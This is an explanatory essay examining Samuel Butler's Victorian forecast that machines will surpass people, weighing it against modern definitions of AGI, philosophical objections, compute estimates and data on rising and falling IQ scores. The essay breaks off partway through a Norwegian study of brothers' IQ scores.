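# Will machines surpass human intelligence? Samuel Butler's forecast and the evidence since

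## What did Samuel Butler forecast, and what would count as its coming true?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English novelist and essayist, wrote one of the first sustained arguments that machines will overtake the people who make them. He first made it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, reworked it several times, and put the fullest version into his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872. The most advanced machines he could point to were steam engines, watches and an iron steamship. The question is now part of the study of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that requires thought when people do it. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited *Erewhon* when he discussed the question in 1951.

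Butler came to the subject through Charles Darwin. After Cambridge he declined to follow his father into the clergy and farmed sheep in New Zealand instead. He got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, and within a few years he was applying Darwin's theory, in which small inherited variations accumulate because the better ones survive, to engines and clocks. Others had come close to this idea. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thought about self-reproducing machines, Benjamin Disraeli had a narrator marvel at machines making machines in 1844, and the American botanist Asa Gray compared the diversification of boats to natural selection in 1860. Butler went further than either by asking where the process would end.

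Butler first made his forecast in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that *The Press* of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863. He compares the lever, which he takes to be the common ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. By comparison, plants and animals seem to have hardly advanced. He asks what creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argues that people daily give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and that self-regulation will in time be to machines what intellect has been to people. He predicts that in the course of ages people will become the inferior race, in the position that horses and dogs hold now, but will probably live comfortably because machines will need people to feed and repair them. Butler ends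 by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this has become impossible, human servitude has already begun.

"Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken piece of night-work"), Butler's reply to himself, appeared in the same newspaper two years later, on 29 July 1865. He was back in England by then and posted it to Christchurch. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his journalism, reprints it. Writing as though he were someone else, Butler corrects "a previous correspondent" for treating machines as creatures in their own right. He now says that machines are limbs people have added to their own bodies.

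In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, an English traveller crosses a mountain range into a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery long ago. He translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so, which appears as "The Book of the Machines" in chapters 23 to 25. Butler presents its argument through two fictional intermediaries, an unnamed Erewhonian author and the traveller, who leaves out whatever seems too obscure to translate.

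### The argument of 1872

The fictional author first argues that machines could become conscious. Someone who knew no physics and saw the young earth, when it was a hot round ball with a cooling crust, would have thought it could never produce a conscious creature, and would have been wrong. Another new kind of mind may therefore still develop. Machines have little consciousness now, but neither does a mollusc, so this doesn't guarantee that they will never have more. He adds that either much of the action people call mechanical already contains some germ of consciousness, in which case the higher machines may contain it too, or people descend from things that had none at all, in which case machines may develop it as well.

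These arguments show only that this is possible, and the case that it is likely rests on how fast machines have developed. In *Erewhon*, he supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and points to how far machines have come in the last thousand. On that scale, he says, the more highly organised machines are creatures of the last five minutes. He does not fear any machine now in use, and thinks most of them are prototypes of later machines, as early reptiles were of man. He is alarmed by "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He also thinks machines can improve by getting smaller, as the watch did in developing from the bulky clock.

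The fictional author considers whether people could keep pace with the machines. He observes that when one locomotive whistles to another, the second now gives way only because its driver can hear. Machines may one day hear for themselves, and later speak a language as intricate as any human one. By that time, children might perhaps learn the differential calculus from their mothers and nurses, as they now learn to speak. He thinks this improbable, and writes that "we cannot calculate on any corresponding advance in man's intellectual or physical powers" that would offset the far greater development apparently in store for the machines. The whole forecast depends on this claim. He leaves open the possibility that human powers could leap ahead, and claims only that nobody is entitled to rely on it.

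The argument that machines will get ahead because they improve faster also assumes that the improvement will continue. The author says that "there seem no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" so long as each generation of machines passes them on with modifications. "Seem" means that he has looked for a limit and not found one, which is some evidence that no limit is near but hardly any that no limit exists.

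It also needs people to go on making the improvements, though the improvements threaten them. They will, he thinks, because none of them can afford to stop. Machines cannot struggle for existence on their own account, so their owners do the struggling. The owner with the better engine prospers, and the owner who keeps the old one loses his trade to a rival. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describe the process as a co-evolution of people and machines that market economics drives. It explains the violence of the remedy, too. If no single owner can stop, the whole country has to stop at once, and the author asks it to destroy every improvement of the past three hundred years. (The Erewhonians wrangle for several years over a washerwoman's mangle and settle on 271.)

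Machines gradually supersede people, until people rank no higher beside them than the beasts of the field now rank beside people. Butler puts no date on this. The novel's fictional author invites his readers to think of a hundred thousand years of accumulated progress. The last of the three chapters, *The Machines*, also contains a shorter figure, that the revolution will hardly come in ten thousand years "or ten times that", but this comes from people who are content to let the machines rule, whose case the author reports in order to reject it. They expect good masters, better food and cheaper clothing, and a change too slow to shock anyone. Butler had described nearly the same comfortable prospect in his 1863 letter, written as Cellarius. The machines in that letter have no jealousy or avarice and excel people in self-control, whereas the novel's author doubts that it will ever be safe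 to put much trust in the moral sense of any machine.

### Butler's replies to four objections

The fictional author argues that machines reproduce, and so could evolve, because other machines help to make nearly all of them. People have to help too, but red clover cannot set seed without the bee, and no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. An ant colony also reproduces, though most of its ants never breed. He likewise asks the reader to think of a complicated machine as "a city or society" whose parts each come from their own breeders, not as a single animal that ought to bear a copy of itself. Butler had been less sure in 1863, when he wrote that the delivery of new machines would always remain in human hands, but allowed a few lines later that they might develop reproductive organs after all. How much of the work of making machines can now be done without people is an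 empirical question that he could not settle.

The author answers the objection that machines have no will of their own by arguing that a man's conduct also follows from his constitution and the forces acting on him. A steam engine on the rails with its steam up must go, whereas its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. But the author says the driver can only choose to stop at points other people have fixed for him, or when an obstacle forces him to. He obeys his employers because they supply him with food and warmth, and he would stop driving if they withheld these, as the engine stops when it runs out of coal. His conduct looks free because nobody knows all the forces, and the author says spontaneity "is only a term for man's ignorance of the gods". If two cowards alike in every respect faced identical terrors a thousand years apart, almost anyone would expect both to run in the same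 way.

This is ordinary determinism, which many philosophers would dispute, but the forecast does not depend on it. Even if people have free will and machines never do, a machine may still calculate, diagnose or drive better than a person.

A third objection is that machines exist only to serve, since people scrap the ones that do not. The author replies that people can no longer do without the service. If steam power were suddenly withdrawn, he argues, a general breakup would follow, as though the population had doubled overnight with no more food. He accuses the machines of having "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", and then claims that these servants gradually become masters, which is a claim more about control than ability.

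Butler concedes the most on versatility. He says a man's life differs from a machine's mostly in degree, though at present the difference is large. Machines already have superhuman strength and accuracy within their own sphere, but their range is narrow. A machine "shows badly in a dilemma", and when something disturbs its normal action it may go from bad to worse. He answers that machines are in their infancy. An oyster can cope with only as many emergencies as it is likely to meet, and people come to harm every day because they fail to adapt. Meanwhile the steam engine has acquired a governor, which regulates its speed, and devices by which it oils itself and signals what it needs, and manufacturers keep the improvements that guard against accidents. These are good examples, but his answer depends entirely on the premise about speed. Machines will become versatile if they go on improving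 as they have, and if that kind of improvement brings versatility.

### Machines as limbs

In the novel, the attack on machines received one serious reply, whose author argues that man is "a machinate mammal". Other animals keep all their limbs in their own bodies, but many of man's are detached, some within reach and some hundreds of miles away. In his view, a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm and given himself an iron hand, and a train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people may own at once.

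Most of this comes from "Lucubratio Ebria", where Butler also presents it as a history. Some early ape learned to carry a stick, which helped it stand upright. It then used the stick to beat its younger brothers, and eventually found that it worked as a lever. As the body came to handle more things, the mind grew with it, and people became able to add to their own powers by forethought. For Butler, an umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, and a man's memory "goes in his pocket-book". Without such additions, he argues, people would have reached their limit long ago and would now advance no faster than other animals.

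That last claim bears directly on the forecast, because the fictional author of the attack compares the fast progress of machines with the slow progress of people. If machines are parts of people, their progress is human progress, and they are not a separate group that could overtake humans. On that view, the machines themselves have always been the "set-off", the offsetting human advance that nobody could count on.

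Butler saw two difficulties with this. One is that the new limbs go to those who can pay for them. In 1865 he joked that the Rothschilds were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen, and in *Erewhon* the defender of machines sorts men into species by horse-power. The other is that machines might even out men's powers so much that the weak would survive as easily as the strong, until the human body decayed into a rudiment. Taylor and Dorin present this fear as Butler's own warning about ever more complex machines, but in the novel he gives it to the machines' defender, as the one serious danger that character sees.

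Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, points out that both sides describe people and tools as shaping each other. Even the enemy of machines writes that machines "act upon man and make him man". The two sides disagree about whether the result still counts as man. A spade does nothing until somebody picks it up, so it is easy to call it a limb. The word fits an engine with its own governor less well. The more of a task a machine can do without an operator, the less the word fits, and a machine that chose its task and did all of it would be a limb only in the sense that it belonged to someone.

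### How seriously did he mean it?

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory of the machine chapters "obviously absurd" and said that he had developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning". He wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity, with some distortion and some departure from scientific method, can make an absurd proposition look plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler, no relation, had defended Christian doctrine by likening its difficulties to those found in nature. Samuel Butler implied that someone who accepted this use of analogy could also use it to prove that steam engines will rule the earth.

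He was writing under some pressure, because reviewers had taken the chapters for a mockery of evolution and he revered Darwin. *Erewhon* had come out anonymously at the end of March, and the *Athenæum* announced his authorship only on 25 May, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler said he had no wish to laugh at Darwin's theory. He was surprised, he wrote, that no reviewer had guessed which book he meant as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He declined to name it there either.

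The text partly supports him. At the climax, the fictional author says he recoils from the thought that anything could ever surpass his race with as much horror as from the thought that his ancestors were ever anything but human. This is a good joke at the fictional author's expense, because he has spent three chapters reasoning from evolution and turns out to be unable to bear it.

Still, Butler worked on the idea for nine years, which suggests it was more than a joke. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he recalled rewriting and enlarging the 1863 letter for a London paper, *The Reasoner*, in July 1865, and then doing so again for the novel. He remarked elsewhere that he had believed more in the view of machines as human limbs than in the view that they would become living rivals, though the rivals amused him more. The limb view led him to a theory of habit and heredity that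 he still thought quite sound in old age. *Babbage Meets Darwin* records that commentators disagree even about whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory.

Butler probably did not expect what his fictional author expected, so anyone who praises him as a prophet is crediting him with a forecast he disowned. That does not weaken the argument. But he admitted that he thought it an example of bad reasoning by analogy, so we should ask how much of it remains without the analogy.

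### Does the conclusion follow?

Butler's forecast still has a lot of content without the saurians, the clover and the bees. It makes a claim about rates of growth, which one can write down.

Suppose there were a single scale on which to measure the ability of machines and of people. People start ahead by a factor of R. Machine ability grows at a steady exponential rate m per year, and human ability at a steady rate h. After t years machines have multiplied their starting ability by e^(mt), and people theirs by e^(ht). The two are equal when e^(mt) = R × e^(ht), which gives

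t = ln(R) / (m − h)

In an invented example, machines start a thousand times worse than people and improve by 2% a year, while people improve by 0.1%. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,000 (about 6.91) by the difference in rates (0.019) gives about 364 years until machines draw level. If machines start a million times worse, the wait only doubles, to about 727 years. Under steady exponential growth, even a huge head start delays the machines surprisingly little, which is why Butler's author can admit that existing machines are harmless prototypes. The human rate of improvement matters far more. If people improve by 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the original thousandfold gap takes 691 years to close, and if they improve by 2% it never closes. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the claim that human progress will not offset that of machines.

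The word "steady" matters even more. Many things that grow exponentially for a while level off in an S-shaped curve as they approach some limit. We can add a limit for the machines to the same example, with people at 1,000 and machines at 1.

| Ceiling on machine ability | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | Machines pass people after about 364 years |
| 2,000 (twice the human starting level) | Machines pass people after about 443 years; people, still improving, pass them again some 250 years later |
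| 1,200 (a fifth above the human starting level) | Machines never catch up |

In the bottom row, the machines never overtake people, even though the ceiling is above the level where people began. The machines rise faster, but they stop at the ceiling while people keep rising. By year 182, people have passed 1,200 and the machines have reached only about 37.

Worse, nobody watching the early part of the curve could tell which row of the table they were in. After a hundred years, the machines with a ceiling of 1,200 are only half a percent behind those with no ceiling. Butler's author looks back over centuries of rapid improvement and sees no limit, but he would see the same thing if a limit lay ahead. To argue that machines will pass people, and not merely approach them, he needs some reason to think that any ceiling lies well above the human level. He gives none in the passage about speed.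 His argument about consciousness and descent does support the claim that the human level is reachable, since nature got from a cinder to a human being, but it doesn't establish how far beyond that level a machine might go.

It also isn't obvious that multiplying, composing a sonnet and calming a frightened child can be measured on a single scale. Each has its own starting gap, its own rates of human and machine improvement, and perhaps its own ceiling, so the formula gives a different date for each, and for some no date at all. The question of when machines will surpass people can therefore be answered only for a specified task.

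### What "surpass" can mean

A machine surpasses people when it does better than they do at a stated task or range of tasks, however small. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human being but can do nothing else. This is usually called narrow superiority. Butler's author already granted it to the machines of 1872 when he called them superhuman in their own sphere. Someone can accept that machines have narrow superiority and still doubt the forecast, and people lose little when a machine has it.

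The opposite standard, superiority at everything, seems too strict. In Butler's terms, people have surpassed the other animals, yet he noticed that those animals remain superior in some ways: the ant and the bee in ordering their communities, the bird in the air, and the dog in self-sacrifice. We do not usually doubt that people have surpassed birds because people cannot fly unaided. By the same standard, machines could surpass people and still do some things worse, perhaps for ever. A list of tasks at which people remain ahead would not by itself refute Butler, since its force would depend on how long it was and whether it included anything important.

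Then there is the question of which people. An average adult, a trained expert and the best individual alive are three different opponents, and for many skills the distance between the first and the last is enormous. An organised group is a different opponent again. A hospital, a laboratory or the mathematical profession can divide up a problem, catch its members' mistakes and keep at the work for decades. A machine might out-diagnose every doctor in a hospital and still run the hospital badly. (Machines can work in groups as well, so a fair comparison has to say how many of them, and at what cost.)

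The last condition to settle is what help people may use, and here the dispute between the two Erewhonian writers has practical consequences. A person tested without notes, a library or a computer is close to the opponent Butler's anti-machinist imagined for the machine. With a computer, the person becomes what the other writer called a "machinate mammal". If the person may also use the machine under test, they can simply hand it the question, so they ought never to do worse than the machine alone, though in practice people sometimes interfere and make the result worse. Such a contest is informative only if the person adds something, because otherwise it compares the machine with itself.

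### AGI and superintelligence

Writers on AI use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as people across most mental work, and "superintelligence" for one far better than the best humans in nearly every field of that work. These definitions leave questions open, such as which people to compare the system with and how much work counts as "most", and writers have answered them differently.

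Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to leave human beings out of it. Intelligence, they proposed, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version one takes every environment that a computer could simulate, finds the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in each, and adds these up with weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

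Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the expected reward, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so that simple environments count for more than complicated ones. This provides the single scale that the catch-up formula requires, but one can only approximate the score, because no procedure can calculate K in general. And since the score is a weighted sum, a machine could beat people on the total while losing to them in many environments, including most of the ones that people care about.

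*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform compared with people, and separately by whether they are narrow or general. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system as well as the top tenth, a "virtuoso" as well as the top hundredth, and a "superhuman" one better than everybody. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only "emerging", the lowest level, performing about as well as an unskilled person. The general category includes the ability to learn new skills but excludes physical tasks. This scheme has no single threshold for AGI, so whether AGI has arrived depends on which level one means.

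*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard for artificial general intelligence at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test follows a model from the psychology of human intelligence testing, dividing mental ability into ten equally weighted parts, such as reasoning, mathematical skill and several kinds of memory. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, its successor of 2025, scored a little under 60%. Both did well on general knowledge but scored almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have replaced both, but their uneven results show why the test covers a range of abilities. A person or machine that was brilliant at mathematics but could remember nothing from one day to the next would fail it.

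The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The first is a theory meant to apply to any agent, the second is a scale for tracking progress, and the third is a checklist with a pass mark. An extremely able but forgetful machine might do very well on the first, rank high on the second for many separate tasks, and fail the third. A forecast of AGI by a certain year therefore depends on the definition used, and two people who name different years may still agree about what the machines will be able to do.

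Butler's forecast goes beyond any ordinary definition of AGI. His fictional author says that people will stand to machines as the beasts of the field stand to people, a gap closer to superintelligence. Butler also wrote of "intellectual or physical powers", so the comparison includes bodily skill, which many definitions of AGI leave out. For the forecast to come true, machines working without human help would have to do far better than people, including organised groups of experts, at most of what people do with their minds and hands. People might still be better at a few things, as birds and dogs are compared with us, but advances in human powers could not be narrowing the gap.

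## Is there any reason in principle why machines could not surpass people?

The best evidence Butler's author had that machines could reach the human level was that nature had already reached it, starting from lifeless rock. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a modern version of that argument in *The Singularity* (2010), along with another argument that starts from the brain.

### Copying the brain, or repeating evolution

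The argument from the brain has three premises:

1. The brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws and act on one another in lawful ways.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If they do, the result will be an artificial intelligence at the human level.

Emulating a brain wouldn't require anyone to understand thought, just as a copyist can reproduce a book in a language he can't read. The second premise rests on the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, given enough computing power and enough detail about the brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so we can learn from the argument what is possible, but very little about when it might happen.

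One objection is that the brain is not only a machine. If something nonphysical helps to produce human behaviour, as Descartes believed, and engineers cannot reproduce it, then human-level machines may be impossible and Butler's forecast wrong. Chalmers accepts that inference and has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical steers the brain in a way no machine could imitate.

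Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. But evolution may have been lucky. Any creature able to consider the question lives on a planet where evolution produced such creatures, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion. What happened on earth is therefore little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Unless a miracle was involved, it does show that ordinary matter, suitably arranged, can do what a human mind does, which is enough to support a claim about what is possible.

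### Is the human brain near the limit?

Neither argument by itself shows that machines could surpass people, since a perfect copy of an average person would be no more intelligent than that person. Chalmers therefore distinguishes methods of making intelligence that people can easily improve from methods that they cannot. Sexual reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Programmers, however, nearly always find ways to improve programs and learning algorithms. Making an emulated brain more accurate stops helping after a certain point, but people could still run it on faster hardware or run many copies together.

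Speed alone would make a large difference. A copy of a good mathematician that ran a thousand times faster than the original would do nearly three years' thinking in a day, without being any cleverer. Machines seem to have plenty of room to be faster than brains. Nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip can change state billions of times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around a hundred metres a second, while optical cables carry them at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and it can't be given extra memory. None of these constraints applies to a data centre, so it is unlikely that the best brain evolution produced under them is also the best that physics allows.

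Chalmers also thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, though he allows that human intelligence might be a local peak with no easy path leading higher. This supports Butler's forecast with a reason it lacked in 1872 for putting the upper limit above the human level, at least for tasks where speed, memory or numbers help. How far above is much less clear. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines would design better machines. That process could take them far beyond the human level, but only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design.

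### How much computation would it take?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several ways of estimating the answer and draws on consultations with more than thirty experts. Carlsmith measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He gives most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, which suggest between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He also scales up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound, since erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy.

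Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second, is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed, a million times as much, at less than 10%. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

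In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17, some 400 times Carlsmith's central figure. Neither could do what a brain does. A computer must also store enough information and move it quickly enough, and above all it needs the right software. Machine learning produces that software through training, which takes far more computation than using the trained system. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needed about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. The estimates therefore make it unlikely that a shortage of raw computation would rule out human-level machines, but they don't show how to build one.

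### Doing better without understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the book and copies out the answers it gives. The answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by rule, does not understand anything merely because it runs the right program. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese, even though the man does not.

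The thought experiment grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so we don't have to settle whether it understands Chinese. If its answers were better than any native speaker's, the room would have surpassed people at answering questions in Chinese. Chalmers also sets Searle's objection aside, by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Whether machines understand or feel anything matters for how people ought to treat them, but it is a separate question from whether they do the work better. Butler's author began with consciousness, but his forecast about intellectual and physical powers doesn't depend on machines being conscious.

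### Gödel's theorem

Some objections do concern performance. To refute Butler's forecast, such an objection has to rule out every kind of machine. If it rules out only one way of building them, the forecast could still come true once somebody finds another.

Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any system of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system did prove G, G would be false, and the system would contradict itself. The system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

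The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. A computer that does mathematics amounts to a system of axioms and rules. If it is consistent, it cannot prove its own G. But a human mathematician can see that G is true, so she is not that computer, and the same reasoning applies to any other computer.

The mathematician can see that G is true *if* the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too. To assert G outright, she has to know that the system is consistent. She may have good grounds for believing this of a simple system, but she has none for a system complicated enough to match her own reasoning, because people cannot list the rules by which they think, let alone show that those rules never produce a contradiction. Even Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, trusted his axioms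 until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) counts Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried that claims of this kind assume human infallibility.

Even if the argument worked, machines might still surpass people. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but he regards it as a physical mechanism. As Chalmers points out, engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes, so Penrose's version would only delay what Butler forecast. Lucas's version denies that the mind is any kind of machine, which would undermine the argument from emulation. But it would show only that people can recognise certain truths that a given machine cannot prove. The machine could still beat them at nearly everything else, including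 most of mathematics, where AI systems have recently produced new results.

### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that computers work by applying explicit rules to symbols, but that human skill mostly does not. An experienced driver senses that the car ahead is about to pull out, and a chess master sees a good move, but neither can state a rule that would let a beginner do the same, so a programmer has no rule to give the computer.

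This was a good criticism of the programs of his day, and Chalmers also doubts that anyone will reach human-level intelligence by writing the program out by hand. But it assumes that somebody must be able to describe a skill before a machine can have it, and machine learning has shown otherwise. A neural network starts with roughly random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them until its answers are good. By 2012 researchers had trained one to classify photographs without writing down what a dog looks like. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without human examples, by playing what Carlsmith puts at about five million games against itself. The computer running such a program still follows rules, but they are rules of arithmetic and don't describe how to play Go.

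Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that works without explicit rules. His argument therefore implied at most that Butler's forecast would take longer to come true, and for many skills that delay has ended. Some skills may still be hard to learn from examples alone, without a body or a life among other people.

### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They hold that nobody can make such a model of a complex system like the brain.

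Complex systems, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, depend on a long history, not just the last step or two, and averaging over many observations of them loses information that matters. Language is one of their main examples. They say no source of samples could supply adequate training material for it. That claim looks much less secure now that systems trained on text can converse fluently. They nevertheless kept the core argument in their 2025 second edition and applied it to the large language models behind modern chatbots. If they are right, the forecast cannot come true.

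In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023), Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They say that complex systems fit no *known* type of model, but to conclude that machines will never succeed, they would have to rule out unknown types too. Rapaport also asks why the model must be so exact. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents overall would already be an improvement.

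The premise about emulation seems even weaker, because a machine doesn't have to predict people to surpass them. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human without containing a model of a human brain, and evolution produced the brain without a model of anything.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

A more recent objection is that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no feasible computer could keep up. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof of this.

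They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample examples of situations together with what people do in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way more often than guesswork would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the situations get larger, though not too fast.

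The proof supposes that Dr. Ingenia has a feasible method that works, and shows that the method could also be used to solve another problem. That problem is to decide, from labelled examples, whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. Computer scientists have shown that this is intractable, given assumptions that most of them accept but nobody has proved. If those assumptions hold, Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

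Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that works on examples from any source a computer can sample efficiently. That includes scrambled data from a cryptographic function, which nobody has shown to resemble anything people do. The proof therefore shows only that no feasible method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, since even a bad chess player's moves mostly follow the rules of chess. If the proof were sound, Guerzhoy argues, the same steps would show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they already do. The same steps would also show that no machine can learn to tell light pictures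 from dark ones.

He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Somebody might still define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is intractable, even for a method well suited to it. That would be a serious result, but it would rule out only one approach, learning to imitate people from records of what they do. A machine can do a task better than people without doing it the way they do, so even a repaired proof would delay the fulfilment of Butler's forecast but not prevent it.

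If the broader claim that no physical process could feasibly produce a user of human language were true, machines could not surpass people. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that a physical process on earth has already produced such users. Either the task is feasible, or an astronomically unlikely event happened here. We cannot quite rule out the second possibility, because on planets where the event did not happen, nobody would exist to ask the question. But Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the unproven assumptions behind claims that the task is intractable.

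## Have human mental and physical powers grown alongside machines?

If nothing in principle keeps machines below the human level, Butler's forecast depends on whether machines improve faster than people. In 1872 nobody had measured how fast human powers were growing. Psychologists introduced standard intelligence tests early in the twentieth century, and athletics officials began ratifying world records soon afterwards, so we now have about a hundred years of figures for both mind and body.

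### Rising test scores

An intelligence test compares a person with a sample of people who took the test when it was new. The publisher sets the sample's average at 100 and scales the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. The publisher periodically draws a new sample, and people who take both versions usually score higher on the old one because the earlier sample performed less well. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented this rise in performance in the 1980s, and psychologists call it the Flynn effect.

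*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, covering almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. IQ scores rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade, or nearly 30 points over the whole period. Scores on tests of "fluid" intelligence, which require reasoning but hardly any prior knowledge, rose by 4.1 points a decade. Finding the next number in a series is one example of such a test. Scores on "crystallized" tests, which measure knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 2.1 points a decade.

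Taken at face value, these figures mean that an average person in 2013 would have outscored about 98% of people in 1909. They also mean that the average person in 1909 would score about 70 today, close to the level at which psychologists consider diagnosing an intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of the people who ran the railways and the telegraph. The tests must measure something narrower than intelligence in the everyday sense, or skills that schooling and modern life have trained.

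IQ also has no natural zero, so three more points do not make a person 3% more able. We therefore cannot use the Flynn effect as the human growth rate in the catch-up formula. We can use it to judge whether people have been improving at certain kinds of problem, and whether they still are.

Human gains on intelligence tests have slowed, and people seem to be levelling off before machines. Fluid scores rose by 0.93 points a year between 1924 and 1935, by 0.43 between 1952 and 1985, and by 0.22 between 1985 and 2013. Crystallized scores had almost stopped rising by 1987, at 0.04 points a year. The usual explanations for the gains include better nutrition, better medical care and longer schooling. These would eventually stop raising scores, since a child who already eats well gains little from more food.

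### The Norwegian brothers

In some countries, intelligence test scores have begun to fall after rising for years. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites earlier evidence of falling scores in 13 countries on four continents. The most informative case is Norway, which tests nearly all its young men for military service.

Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg analysed the IQ scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). The average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989, according to Reason magazine's report on the study, *People Are Getting Dumber*. One proposed genetic explanation for the fall was that less able parents were having more children, and that improvements in health and schooling had hidden the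 effect for a while.

Comparing brothers can test this. If the cause is that some families have more children than others, scores should fall across the population but not between an older and a younger brother with the same parents, because the younger one does not inherit worse genes. The researchers therefore compared the trend among first-born sons with the trend within families. They had to correct for the fact that later-born sons tend to score lower anyway, that the brothers of very high scorers tend to be nearer the average, and that more men had no score towards the end of the period. The men without scores tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than in the raw figures.

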